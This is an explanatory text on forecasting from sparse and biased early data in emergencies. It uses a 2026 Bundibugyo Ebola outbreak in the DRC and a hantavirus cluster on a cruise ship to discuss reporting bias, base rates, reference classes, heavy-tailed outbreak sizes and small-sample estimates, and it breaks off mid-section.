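# Base rates and forecasting from sparse, biased early data in emergencies

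## What early counts measure and why they mislead

Forecasters in an emergency estimate how large a disaster is, and how large it will become, before most of the information about it has arrived. In the first days of an epidemic, an earthquake or a flood, officials have only a few reports, mostly from the places and people they can reach most easily, and those reports describe the situation days or weeks earlier. Forecasters therefore usually start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of past cases, and adjust their estimate as evidence about the present case comes in. How far they should adjust it depends on what the early numbers measure.

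The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) shows nearly all the ways early counts can mislead. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, which is related to the better-known Zaire species but had only two earlier recorded outbreaks, in 2007 and 2012. The Congolese government declared the outbreak on 15 May.

### From an infection to a line in a table

A patient enters a case count only after a series of steps, any of which can fail. *Case of Bundibugyo Virus Disease in Goma, Democratic Republic of the Congo* describes one patient who went through most of these steps. A 35-year-old woman travelled from Bunia, in Ituri province, to Goma with the body of a person who had possibly died of the virus. Six days after arriving, she had a fever and began treatment for malaria. Four days later, she had bloody diarrhoea and began taking a drug for amoebic dysentery. She entered hospital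 only when she grew worse, and a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, came back positive. She therefore could not have been included in any Ebola count for at least ten days after she arrived. If the fever had passed on its own, she would probably never have been diagnosed with anything but malaria.

Some of this delay is biological. In its first notice of the outbreak, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) put the incubation period at 2 to 21 days and warned that the early symptoms (fever, fatigue, headache) are hard to tell from those of malaria. Patients then have to seek care, and many do not. In the early October edition of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), 264 of the 372 most recent deaths had occurred in the community and 108 in treatment centres. Those community deaths were still counted, but people who recover at home are much less likely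 to be counted.

A patient who reaches a clinic still needs a test that can detect the virus. The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 early samples and found nothing. It was using an assay specific to the Zaire species, while the national laboratory in Kinshasa had one that covers the wider virus family, according to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. On 14 May the Kinshasa laboratory detected the virus in 8 of 13 samples (Akem and Oben, *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, 2026).

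Official tables list suspected cases, which fit the symptom definition, and confirmed cases, which have a positive laboratory result. Neither count gives the number of infected people, and that number may not lie between them, because suspected cases include people with malaria, confirmed cases leave out anyone who wasn't tested, and people who stay at home appear in neither count. A confirmation can also be overturned. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) at first listed a traveller in Kinshasa as a laboratory-confirmed case, but WHO corrected it on 17 May after a second test came back negative.

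The way case records are compiled can also distort early data. Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026) describes how curators build a public line list, a table with one row per case, from official and unofficial sources. When they have no date of death, they enter the date of the report. When officials announce a death without saying which case it belongs to, the curators assign it to the most recent case in that health zone that has no outcome yet. Recoveries are mostly missing because official reports do not consistently give them by zone. The curators' rules are sensible and openly stated, but they would partly determine any estimate of the time from confirmation to death based on the table.

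The losses along the chain compound. Suppose that four in five infected people seek care, that clinicians suspect Ebola in four-fifths of those, and that sampling, detection and reporting each keep four-fifths of the remaining cases. The official count would then include 0.8⁵, or about a third, of infections, although each step loses only a fifth. These figures are invented, but the result falls within the 30 to 40% that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, thought the official count might cover in August, according to CGTN's *DR Congo Ebola cases top 5,200* (2026). *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) cites an estimate of 13% for COVID-19 up to September 2020.

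Even the starting date of an outbreak depends on this chain. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April. In August, WHO's regional director for Africa said genetic sequencing indicated that the virus had been circulating since mid-February, according to *WHO: Ebola outbreak began in February* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. By that estimate, the virus had been spreading for about ten weeks before the first entry in the table.

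### Small numbers, selection and delay

Early counts have three separate defects, and they call for different remedies.

Estimates from small samples vary widely by chance. Eight positives in 13 samples is 62%, but the 95% interval for the underlying share runs from about 35% to 82%. WHO (2026) reported on 29 May that laboratories had analysed 648 samples by 27 May and found 125 positive. That is 19%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 22%.

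The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. More likely, the teams changed whom they sampled, starting with the most alarming clusters and then including a wider range of cases. A larger sample does not correct the bias from this selective collection. Suppose 30% of people infected with a disease become severely ill, and a health system records 60% of the severe cases but 30% of the mild ones. Of 1,000 infected people, it records 180 severe and 210 mild cases, so 46% of its patients appear severe. With ten recorded patients, the interval would run from roughly 15% to 77% and include the true 30%. With a thousand, it would run from 43% to 49% and exclude it. In general, the expected squared error of such an estimate is the square of its bias plus p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share expected in the records and n is the number of records. Only the second term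 shrinks as n grows.

WHO took the 8 positives in 13 samples, along with other signs, to mean that the outbreak was probably much larger than reported. That was a fair inference, because when testers find the virus in most of the samples they test, they are probably testing too little. WHO later said that the 19% positive share was likely an underestimate because over 100 samples were still untested. That reasoning is harder to follow. Untested samples lower the count of confirmed cases, but they lower the positive share only if the virus is more common in them than in the samples already tested.

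Delay differs in that waiting corrects it, though only for past dates. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026), a study of COVID-19, models the time from infection to report as the sum of two random times, the incubation period and the lag from first symptoms to report. Its values for Tokyo give an average total of about twelve days. In an epidemic that doubles every week, a delay of that length means the count includes only about a third of the infections so far, even if all of them are eventually reported. Today's figures may be nearly complete in a month, but the newest figures will then have the same gap.

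The usual directions of error are these:

| Defect | Case count | Growth rate | Death ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers | Either way | Either way, often by a lot | Either way, often by a lot |
| Selective collection | Confirmed cases too low; suspected cases sometimes too high | Too high while testing expands; too low when teams lose access | Too high if teams find severe cases first; too low if deaths at home go unrecorded |
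| Delay | Too low | Too low if the latest days pass for complete; too high while laboratories clear a backlog | Too low, because deaths come later than the cases they belong to |

The last column matters a good deal in this outbreak, where the crude death ratio rose from 14% of confirmed cases in late May to almost 50% in December.

Growth rates can sometimes be measured correctly from incomplete, late reports. Suppose infections grow as e^(rt), officials report a constant share a of them, and every report is d days late. The reported curve is then a × e^(r(t − d)), which is the true curve multiplied by the constant a × e^(−rd). It is too low everywhere but still grows at rate r. An epidemiologist can therefore measure the doubling time correctly even if only a tenth of cases are reported, as long as that share doesn't change.

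Reported counts grow at the same rate as true cases only if the share of cases reported stays constant, which it rarely does early in an emergency. If true cases grow at a rate r and the reported share grows at a rate g, the reported count grows at r + g. When a health system goes from finding 10% of cases to finding 20% in two weeks, a flat epidemic seems to double in that time. *Reservoir* (2026), a collection of simulated epidemics for training and testing models, distorts the true numbers with a reported share that improves over the outbreak, reporting delays that shorten, weekend dips, and laboratory errors that come in batches. Both the improving share and the shortening delays make growth look faster than it is.

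Early counts can also err in the other direction. Around the start of October, officials had 278 new confirmations for the latest week, the lowest figure since mid-June, according to CIDRAP's *DR Congo Ebola cases grow, deaths top 4,000*. Wessam Mankoula, an epidemiologist at Africa CDC, cautioned that insecurity and community resistance had kept surveillance teams from working in several health zones. WHO, which used only completed weeks, reported a slight rise in weekly cases over three weeks, from 475 to 487. The two bodies may not have been counting the same weeks, but a reader who saw only the first figure would have thought the outbreak was shrinking.

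### The counts from May to December

Most of the record comes from WHO's notices, including its notice of 8 June (WHO, 2026) and the December edition of *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which gives the latest figure. WHO's weekly situation report, *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), gives the confirmed count for 18 May. Figures for other dates come from *Ebola disease in DRC* (2026), a travel-health bulletin from TravelHealthPro; *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), a modelling report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; and *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists.

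| Data as of (2026) | Suspected, DRC | Confirmed, DRC | Source for confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May (declaration) | 246 | 8 | WHO |
| 18 May | 516 | 33 | WHO |
| 20 May | 600 | 51 | TravelHealthPro |
| 27 May | 906 | 125 | WHO |
| 2 June | – | 363 | *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* |
| 6 June | – | 515 | WHO |
| 4 July | – | 1,528 | Global.health |
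| 22 August | – | 5,514 | ESCMID |
| Early October | – | about 8,300 | CIDRAP |
| 6 October | – | 8,728 | WHO |
| 2 December | – | 12,550 | WHO |

The cumulative count of confirmed cases doubled about every three days between 15 and 27 May, every five days from then to 6 June, every eighteen days to 4 July, and every twenty-six days to 22 August. Some of that slowing may be real, but the early pace owed a lot to testing. *WHO: Sharp Decline in Number of Suspected Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Cases* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that laboratories had run fewer than 1,500 tests between mid-May and 3 June and were about to expand to as many as 1,000 a day. WHO attributed part of the early June rise to newly tested backlog and warned on its chart that newly confirmed cases were not necessarily new infections. The counts alone do not show how much of the change in pace came from the spread of the virus and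 how much from testing.

The suspected column stops in May because suspected cases could no longer be followed as one series. By 3 June, officials had cut the list of suspected cases from over 1,000 to 116 as they confirmed people or ruled them out.

Small disagreements between official sources are normal and usually matter less than they seem to. WHO's director-general gave 344 confirmed cases for the DRC at a briefing on 3 June, fewer than the 363 in the table for the day before. On 3 December Africa CDC gave 12,515 cases for all affected countries, according to Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026), fewer than WHO had for the DRC alone a day earlier. The most likely reason is that the sources used different cut-off dates. Officials can announce a figure several days after its data end, so a growth rate that mixes announcement dates with cut-off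 dates will be wrong.

### Four questions behind one number

"How many cases are there?" can mean at least four things, and forecasters who disagree are sometimes just answering different ones.

Officials had reported 8,728 Ebola cases as of 6 October, but nobody knows how many people had been infected by then. Xinhua's *Ebola cases top 11,000 at 6-month mark, challenges remain* (2026) reports that in November only about 11% of new cases had a link to a known contact, against a target of 95%. Most patients therefore came from chains of infection that nobody was following, which suggests a wide gap between reported cases and infections. The number of people infected by some later date will depend on the virus, human behaviour and the response. The number of cases officials ever report will also depend on the laboratories, roads, salaries and armed groups of eastern Congo.

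The reported total and the true number of infections can move in opposite directions. A new laboratory raises the reported total, but if it gets patients into isolation sooner, it lowers the number of infections. An attack on a clinic can lower the reported total and raise the number of infections. Forecasters mostly predict reported counts because somebody can check them later. For example, a forecast made in October of how many confirmed cases WHO would give for the DRC on 2 December can now be checked against the actual figure of 12,550. No comparable figure exists for infections, and a good record of predicting reported counts is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting infections.

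### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Since the early reports are weak evidence, a forecaster needs a rule for how much weight to give them. Bayes' rule is the standard one. It starts from a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence, and yields a posterior, the probability afterwards. In its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. The prior often comes from a base rate.

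Of the samples analysed by late May, 19% were positive. If that figure, rounded to 20%, is the prior for a patient in Ituri who met the definition of a suspected case at that time, then 200 of 1,000 such patients have the virus and 800 do not. If a suitable test detects 90% of infections and gives a false positive in 1% of uninfected people (illustrative values, not those of any particular kit), it will be positive for 180 of the infected patients and 8 of the others. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 96% chance (180/188) of having the virus. Of the 812 patients who test negative, 20, or 2.5%, are infected.

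The assay in Bunia responded only to the Zaire species. If it does not react to Bundibugyo virus at all, practically all of the same 1,000 patients would test negative, infected or not. A negative result would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the posterior would be the same 20% as the prior. The 20 negative results from Rwampara were therefore good evidence against the Zaire species but almost no evidence against an Ebola outbreak.

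The rule does not correct a bad prior. The 20% applies to people whom teams had already selected for sampling in May. For a feverish patient in a distant city with no known cases, the starting probability might be 1 in 1,000, and the same positive result would raise it only to about 8%.

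## Choosing a base rate before the data are informative

When the Congolese government declared the Ebola outbreak in May 2026, laboratories had confirmed eight cases. Nobody could have told from those eight whether the outbreak would end with a hundred cases or ten thousand. Earlier Ebola outbreaks were a better guide, but a forecaster still had to decide which ones to use.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, gave the classic argument for starting from past cases. The two psychologists divided what a forecaster knows into singular information, which concerns the case at hand, and distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. People rely mostly on the singular kind, they argued, even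 when it is scanty and unreliable. A builder may reasonably think a strike, a late delivery and a spell of bad weather are each unlikely, and still face a substantial chance of at least one of them. If he asks how long such buildings usually take, the answer already includes all these delays. Kahneman and Tversky called this the external approach. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called it the outside view, the name forecasters now use, according to Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*

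In the 1977 procedure, the forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the present case, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and then moves the estimate towards the class average. If ρ is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, the corrected estimate is ρ times as far from the average as the intuitive one. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

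Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, and the evidence since then is thin for such a popular procedure. Beck, a professional forecaster, cites research from forecasting tournaments in which using base rates was associated with better accuracy. But nikos (2022), in *Creating a database for base rates*, found little systematic research on how well base rates predict events or how best to use them.

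Kahneman and Tversky also conceded that their method will very rarely predict an exceptional outcome. They argued that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by predicting many others that never happen, which is usually not worthwhile. That argument is weaker in an emergency, where missing a giant outbreak can do far more harm than several false alarms. But the forecaster can keep the base rate and still warn of the extreme by stating its probability as well as a best guess.

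### From a question to a count

In an emergency, the procedure is to state the outcome exactly, list several reference classes, count how often the outcome occurred in each, condition on what is already known, and combine the results.

The first step is to define the outcome, because its wording determines what a forecaster can count. Nobody can count "big outbreaks" without a threshold. If the outcome is "officials will report more than 3,000 cases before the outbreak ends," the forecaster can check how often past outbreaks passed that number, provided their case counts are roughly comparable.

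Choosing the reference class is harder, because the same event can be classified in many ways and its probability can change with the classification. In 2007, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. The 2026 outbreak can be classified as an Ebola outbreak, a Bundibugyo outbreak, an outbreak in a conflict zone or one that officials found late, and each description gives a different set of past cases.

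A narrow reference class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer cases. John Venn described this trade-off in the nineteenth century, in a passage Beck quotes, and Kahneman and Tversky encountered it again with books by the same author and books of the same general type. No formula gives the best compromise. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a forecaster, argues that choosing among reference classes always depends on some model of what causes the outcome, so the outside view is never fully independent of the inside view. Its example is estimating how long North Korea's leader will live. He can be classed with men his age in his country, with his own family, or with dictators of small nuclear powers, a class that has hardly any members.

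The freedom to choose a reference class is easy to abuse. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. The article's reference class was candidates who are good with the media but could never be president, which assumed he would lose. The chapter recommends using simple classes, or averaging over many, so that no single choice dominates. A forecaster should also report the spread between the classes' base rates, since it is often larger than the sampling error within any one class.

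Conditioning means removing the past cases that ended before the point the present case has reached. The same chapter, written in November 2021, estimates the chance that Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run to the end, or 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, and five of the nine unfinished terms had ended sooner. Excluding those five terms, the share is 49 of 53, or 92%.

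### Ebola outbreaks since 1976

CDC, the US public health agency, publishes a list of all known Ebola outbreaks. The list has 37 entries after excluding laboratory accidents, the Reston species (which does not make people ill), cases that travellers carried out of a larger outbreak, and the 2026 outbreak. Sixteen of the entries are in the DRC, consistent with CDC's description of the 2025 outbreak as the country's sixteenth. Only two of the 37 passed 3,000 cases: the West African epidemic that began in 2014, with 28,610, and the 2018–2020 outbreak in eastern DRC, with 3,470.

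| Reference class | Outbreaks | Passed 3,000 cases | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | 2 | 5% | 1.5–18% |
| In the DRC | 16 | 1 | 6% | 1–28% |
| In North Kivu or Ituri | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5–70% |
| Caused by Bundibugyo virus | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0–66% |
| More than 100 cases | 11 | 2 | 18% | 5–48% |
| More than 300 cases | 5 | 2 | 40% | 12–77% |

Counting only outbreaks that reached 300 cases raises the base rate from 5% to 40%. Thirty-two of the 37 outbreaks ended before reaching that size, so they are irrelevant to an outbreak that has already passed it. The 2026 outbreak had 363 confirmed cases by 2 June, so from then on 5% was the wrong base rate for it, even though that figure came from a larger sample.

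The 40% is fragile because it is based on only five outbreaks, the two giants and three others that had 315, 318 and 425 cases. If responders had stopped the 2018 outbreak at 2,900 cases, the share would be 20%. The share also depends on how outbreaks are counted. CDC has four separate entries for Gabon and the Republic of the Congo between 2001 and 2003, with 59, 65, 143 and 35 cases. *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), from the EU's disease agency, ECDC, treats that period as a single outbreak but gives it 124 cases, which is the sum of only the first two entries. If all four entries count as one outbreak, its 302 cases put it in the class above 300, and the share falls to two in six, or 33%.

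The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because they treat the outbreaks as independent. CDC attributes two of the three small outbreaks in North Kivu to virus that had persisted in survivors of the 2018–2020 outbreak, so those two are partly a continuation of the large outbreak in the same class.

The date on which the 2026 outbreak entered the class above 300 cases depends on which cases are counted. Rossow, McHale and colleagues (2026), in *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks*, compared it with four earlier outbreaks and noted that the case definitions differ. The figures for 2007, 2012 and 2014 include suspected, probable and confirmed cases, those for 2018 include probable and confirmed cases, and those for 2026 include only confirmed cases. A forecaster who included suspected cases, as the figures for 2007, 2012 and 2014 do, would have put the outbreak above 300 by 18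 May, about two weeks earlier than one who counted only confirmed cases.

The comparison by Rossow and colleagues is useful for judging how fast the 2026 outbreak grew. That outbreak had 5,458 confirmed cases in its first 100 days, and no earlier Ebola outbreak had more than 800 in the same period. But the comparison would be a poor source for a base rate. The researchers chose the two largest past outbreaks and the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, so anyone counting from their list would conclude that half of all outbreaks pass 3,000 cases. Any list of events chosen because they became famous has the same problem.

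For early June, a forecast of around 30% that the outbreak would pass 3,000 cases seems reasonable, and a higher one could be justified because the outbreak was already unusually large when officials found it. The reference classes that ignore the outbreak's size were out of date by then, and the two Bundibugyo outbreaks were too few to be very informative. The remaining count gave 33% or 40%, depending on the counting method, and the tail model described below gives about 20%. The outbreak passed 3,000 cases between early July and late August, which is evidence against staying at 5% but cannot show whether 30% or 60% was the better forecast.

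### Heavy tails

The sizes of Ebola outbreaks are heavy-tailed: a few very large outbreaks account for most of the cases. The simplest model of such a quantity is the Pareto distribution. Above some minimum size u, it sets the probability of exceeding x at

P(X > x) = (u/x)^a

where the exponent a measures how quickly large sizes become rare. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Dividing the probability of exceeding kx by the probability of exceeding x gives

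P(X > kx | X > x) = k^(−a)

Under this model, the probability does not depend on the size x, so an outbreak that has reached 3,000 cases is just as likely to grow tenfold as one that has reached 300.

The standard estimate of a is the number of outbreaks divided by the sum of ln(x/u) over all of them. For the eleven outbreaks above 100 cases, it is 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.2. The chance that an outbreak with 300 cases will pass 3,000 is 10^(−0.67), or 21%. Changing a by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 13% to 34%. The Pareto model also gives an outbreak with 3,000 cases a 21% chance of reaching 30,000, while an exponential distribution with the same average as CDC's list gives it less than one chance in a trillion.

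The 21% is lower than the 40% from direct counting because the model also uses the outbreaks that stopped between 100 and 300 cases. The extra data make the estimate steadier, provided outbreak sizes follow a Pareto distribution.

There is good reason to expect roughly this shape. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that epidemic sizes can be extremely heavy-tailed even if growth rates are not. Suppose an epidemic's size after t days is e^(rt), and the growth rate r varies between epidemics according to an exponential distribution with mean m. The size exceeds x when r exceeds ln(x)/t, which has probability x^(−1/(mt)), a Pareto tail with a = 1/(mt). If the average growth rate is 5% a day, a is 0.67 after 30 days, so ordinary differences in growth rate are enough to produce very large epidemics within a month.

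Branching-process theory, in which each patient infects a random number of others, gives another reason to expect a few very large outbreaks. If that number averages exactly one, the final size has a tail exponent of ½, so a large outbreak has a 32% chance of growing tenfold. House (2014), in *Epidemiological dynamics of Ebola outbreaks*, analysed all the completed outbreaks and estimated that the average was just below one, which means that most outbreaks die out quickly but a few become very large first. House also repeated the analysis with a hypothetical outbreak of several thousand cases added to the record. Adding such a case is a sensible test for any short record, though the epidemic then under way in West Africa grew to several times that size.

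#### Why the historical average misleads

At the end of 2013, the 23 Ebola outbreaks on the list had an average size of 103 cases. The largest was in Uganda in 2000, with 425 cases, as *A review of epidemiological parameters from Ebola outbreaks* (Van Kerkhove, Bento and colleagues, 2015) also found. By the end of 2025, the average was 946, and the West African epidemic alone accounted for 82% of cases. Including the 2026 outbreak's count up to early December raises the average to about 1,250, while the median of the 37 outbreaks is 51.

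The average is a poor forecast for the next outbreak because it depends so much on the most recent very large one. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average does not converge as the record grows. Kahneman and Tversky's last step, moving an estimate towards the class average, also makes little sense when only two of the 37 outbreaks were larger than that average. A forecaster can avoid this by applying the correction to the logarithm of the size, or by using the shares of outbreaks above fixed thresholds, as in the table.

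The exponent is also unstable. With the outbreaks known at the end of 2013, the same calculation would have given 1.1, which implies a finite average and only an 8% chance that an outbreak with 300 cases reaches 3,000. Two outbreaks account for most of the change since then.

#### The dispute over epidemic deaths

In 2020, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined the deaths in 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and concluded that the tail exponent was below 1. Taleb infers from this that nobody should base risk management on an expected average or a point estimate.

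Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and obtained an exponent of 0.34 for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, even lower than the Ebola figure. But he found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, fitted at least as well and covered all 72 epidemics. Such a distribution has a finite mean. Corral also showed that the two diagnostic checks Cirillo and Taleb relied on did not distinguish the real epidemics from simulated log-normal ones. One of the checks estimates the average excess above a threshold, an average that does not exist if the exponent is below 1.

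Corral's statistical criticism is persuasive, but it changes less in practice than one might expect. His two fitted curves give these chances of a further tenfold increase in deaths:

| Deaths so far | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 million | 45% | 33% |
| 10 million | 45% | 23% |

The curves differ only where there are hardly any data. And although the log-normal curve has a finite mean, that mean is about 26 million deaths, while the median is about 70,000. Fewer than one epidemic in 25 would exceed the average. Taleb's practical advice therefore holds up even if his tail is too heavy. (None of these exponents should replace the Ebola estimate, since they describe deaths in history's largest epidemics.)

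In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues used a more uniform record covering four centuries. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by world population and duration, and also found that the probability falls slowly as intensity rises. They estimated that epidemics as intense as the 1918 influenza occur on average every 400 years under today's conditions, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years. In a conference version of the work, they reported that the yearly probability of such an event had ranged from 0.27% to 1.75% since 1600, a variation that a simple count over the whole period would not show. They also estimated that the risk could as much as triple in the coming decades as diseases pass more often from animals to people.

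### Events seen rarely or never

No Bundibugyo outbreak before 2026 had passed 3,000 cases, but a probability of zero would have been absurd after only two outbreaks. Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero. If an event occurred in s of n past opportunities, the rule estimates its probability at the next one as

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after it has occurred s times in n trials. The rule follows from Bayes' rule if every probability between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at the start. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and leads to (s + ½)/(n + 1). The Haldane prior gives those values still more weight, and leads to the raw share s/n.

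| Past record | Raw share | Jeffreys | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundibugyo outbreaks above 3,000 cases (0 of 2) | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| All outbreaks above 3,000, at the end of 2013 (0 of 23) | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| All outbreaks above 3,000, at the end of 2025 (2 of 37) | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Outbreaks above 300 that passed 3,000 (2 of 5) | 40% | 42% | 43% |

The choice of prior matters little when an event has occurred in two of five cases, but it determines nearly the whole estimate when the event has occurred in neither of two. With no record at all, Laplace's rule gives 50%. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* notes the odd implication that George Washington would have had an even chance of resigning, and suggests taking the prior from a wider reference class.

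These formulas need a number of opportunities. Often there is only a length of time, and then a gamma-Poisson estimate is more natural. It assumes that events arrive independently at an unknown constant rate, and describes the initial uncertainty about that rate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape α and a scale set by β years. After k events in T years, the estimated rate is (α + k)/(β + T) a year. The chance of at least one event in the next t years is

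1 − [(β + T)/(β + T + t)]^(α + k)

The Jeffreys version sets α to ½ and β to 0, so that the estimated rate is (k + ½)/T.

#### The hantavirus cluster on the MV Hondius

In May 2026, health authorities in several countries were monitoring passengers from the cruise ship MV Hondius after a cluster of infections with hantavirus, which causes a rare and deadly disease. *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2026), a monthly update from the forecasting platform Metaculus, gave a 2% chance that WHO would declare hantavirus an international emergency that year.

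Past declarations provide a first check. WHO declared eight international emergencies between mid-2007, when the present rules took effect, and the end of 2024. The gamma-Poisson estimate with the Jeffreys prior is 8.5/17.5, or 0.49 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one declaration, for any disease, between 15 May, when Metaculus published the forecast, and the end of 2026 was about 26%.

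None of the eight concerned hantavirus, so k = 0, and the same formula gives 1.8% for the rest of the year, or 3.5% with α = 1 instead of ½. The agreement with Metaculus is partly luck, because this class consists of ordinary stretches of time, most of them without a worrying hantavirus cluster like the one in May 2026.

A better reference class would be past clusters with possible person-to-person spread, none of which had led to an international emergency. The estimate then depends heavily on how many such clusters there were. With five, Laplace's rule gives 14% and the Jeffreys prior gives 8%. To reach 2%, a forecaster would need 48 clusters with Laplace's rule or 24 with the Jeffreys prior. A forecaster who said 2% with fewer clusters was relying on knowledge of the disease.

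The Metaculus forecasters did have such knowledge. They noted that people usually pass on the virus only after acute symptoms begin, which makes quarantine easier, and that nobody had yet confirmed a secondary infection linked to the ship's cluster. But the incubation period of one to eight weeks made contacts hard to follow. They gave a 15% chance that the outbreak would include at least five people who had not been passengers. If an emergency declaration would have required that much spread, the two forecasts imply that the chance of a declaration after such spread was about 13% (2/15). That seems plausible, though perhaps slightly high.

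The question runs until the end of December 2026. In early December, the health emergencies that WHO featured on its website included Ebola and cholera but not hantavirus, so the answer will very probably be no. WHO declared an emergency after 15 May, but for Ebola. A "no" on hantavirus would be little evidence about which prior was better, because it would be nearly as likely under a forecast of 8% as under one of 2%.

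### Faults of historical lists

None of these estimates corrects for the bias in the historical record, where small events are the most likely to be missing. CDC's list has two outbreaks with fewer than 20 cases before 2000 and eleven since. Better laboratories and surveillance probably explain much of that difference, although the virus may also have reached people more often. The list has no human outbreaks between 1979 and 1994.

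Misdiagnosis can leave Ebola cases off the list or add cases of other diseases to it. Doctors first thought the 1994 outbreak in Gabon was yellow fever, and researchers did not identify it as Ebola until 1995. In Sudan in 2004, officials reclassified several suspected Ebola cases as measles. Investigators found the single 1977 case in the DRC only in retrospect, and there is no way to know how many similar cases remain undetected because nobody went back to look.

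Lists of past epidemics become less complete the further back they go. In the data that Cirillo and Taleb used, Corral found only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths, only two were in the older half of the list. Cirillo and Taleb had argued that resampling the data could account for the gaps. Corral replied, correctly, that resampling an incomplete list cannot restore the missing epidemics.

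Unrecorded small outbreaks distort some base rates much more than others. Eighteen of the 37 Ebola outbreaks had fewer than 50 cases. If another 18 of that size went unrecorded, the true share of outbreaks that passed 3,000 cases would be 3.6% instead of 5.4%, and the estimated number of outbreaks per year would be about a third too low. Among outbreaks that passed 300 cases, the share that went on to pass 3,000 would still be two in five.

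## Combining a base rate with a handful of observations

Once a few patients have recovered or died, a forecaster can compare the new cases with the base rate. The hantavirus cluster on the MV Hondius is a useful example because it was so small. By 27 May 2026, WHO had counted 13 cases and three deaths, a crude case fatality rate of 23%. The cause was Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people, and doctors in Chile and Argentina had decades of earlier cases for comparison.

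### What thirteen patients can show

The exact 95% interval for the fatality rate, given three deaths in 13 cases, runs from 5% to 54%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of three or more deaths among 13 patients would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of three or fewer would be the same. The cluster alone therefore could not show whether the disease kills one patient in 15 or half of them.

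The crude ratio was also unstable. On 8 May, WHO had reported eight cases and three deaths, or 38%. Nobody else died in the next three weeks, but five more cases lowered the ratio to 23%, and at least two of those cases were found only through weekly testing of contacts. With so few cases, the classification of even one patient can change the ratio substantially. In *Stochastic Scenario Analysis of Andes Virus Outbreak aboard MV Hondius Cruise Ship*, Subedi, Karami and colleagues (2026) gave a ratio of 27% among confirmed cases, or three deaths in 11. But WHO had classified one of the three deaths as a probable case, so the ratio should have been two in 11, or 18%.

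If none of n patients has died yet, a forecaster can still calculate an upper limit for the death ratio. If the true ratio is p and the patients' outcomes are independent, the chance of no deaths is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. This approximation, called the rule of three, applies to any event that has not occurred in n independent trials.

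The rule applies to any event, not only to deaths. According to WHO, some 336 low-risk contacts of the ship's patients had finished monitoring themselves for symptoms by 2 July, and all 13 cases so far were people who had travelled on board. If none of the 336 fell ill, the risk of illness for such a contact was probably below 3/336, or 0.9%.

The rule of three is a poor approximation when there are very few trials. For the West African Ebola epidemic, CDC lists one case each in Italy, Senegal, Spain and the United Kingdom, and no deaths among the four. The rule gives an upper limit of 75% for the death ratio, while the exact limit is 53%. Both limits are above the 40% death ratio of the whole epidemic, so four survivors are compatible with it. Spain's entry also leaves out the evacuated patient who infected the Spanish health worker and later died. Including that patient would change the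 count from no deaths in four cases to one death in five.

### Imaginary patients

The usual prior for a proportion is a beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at a death ratio p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

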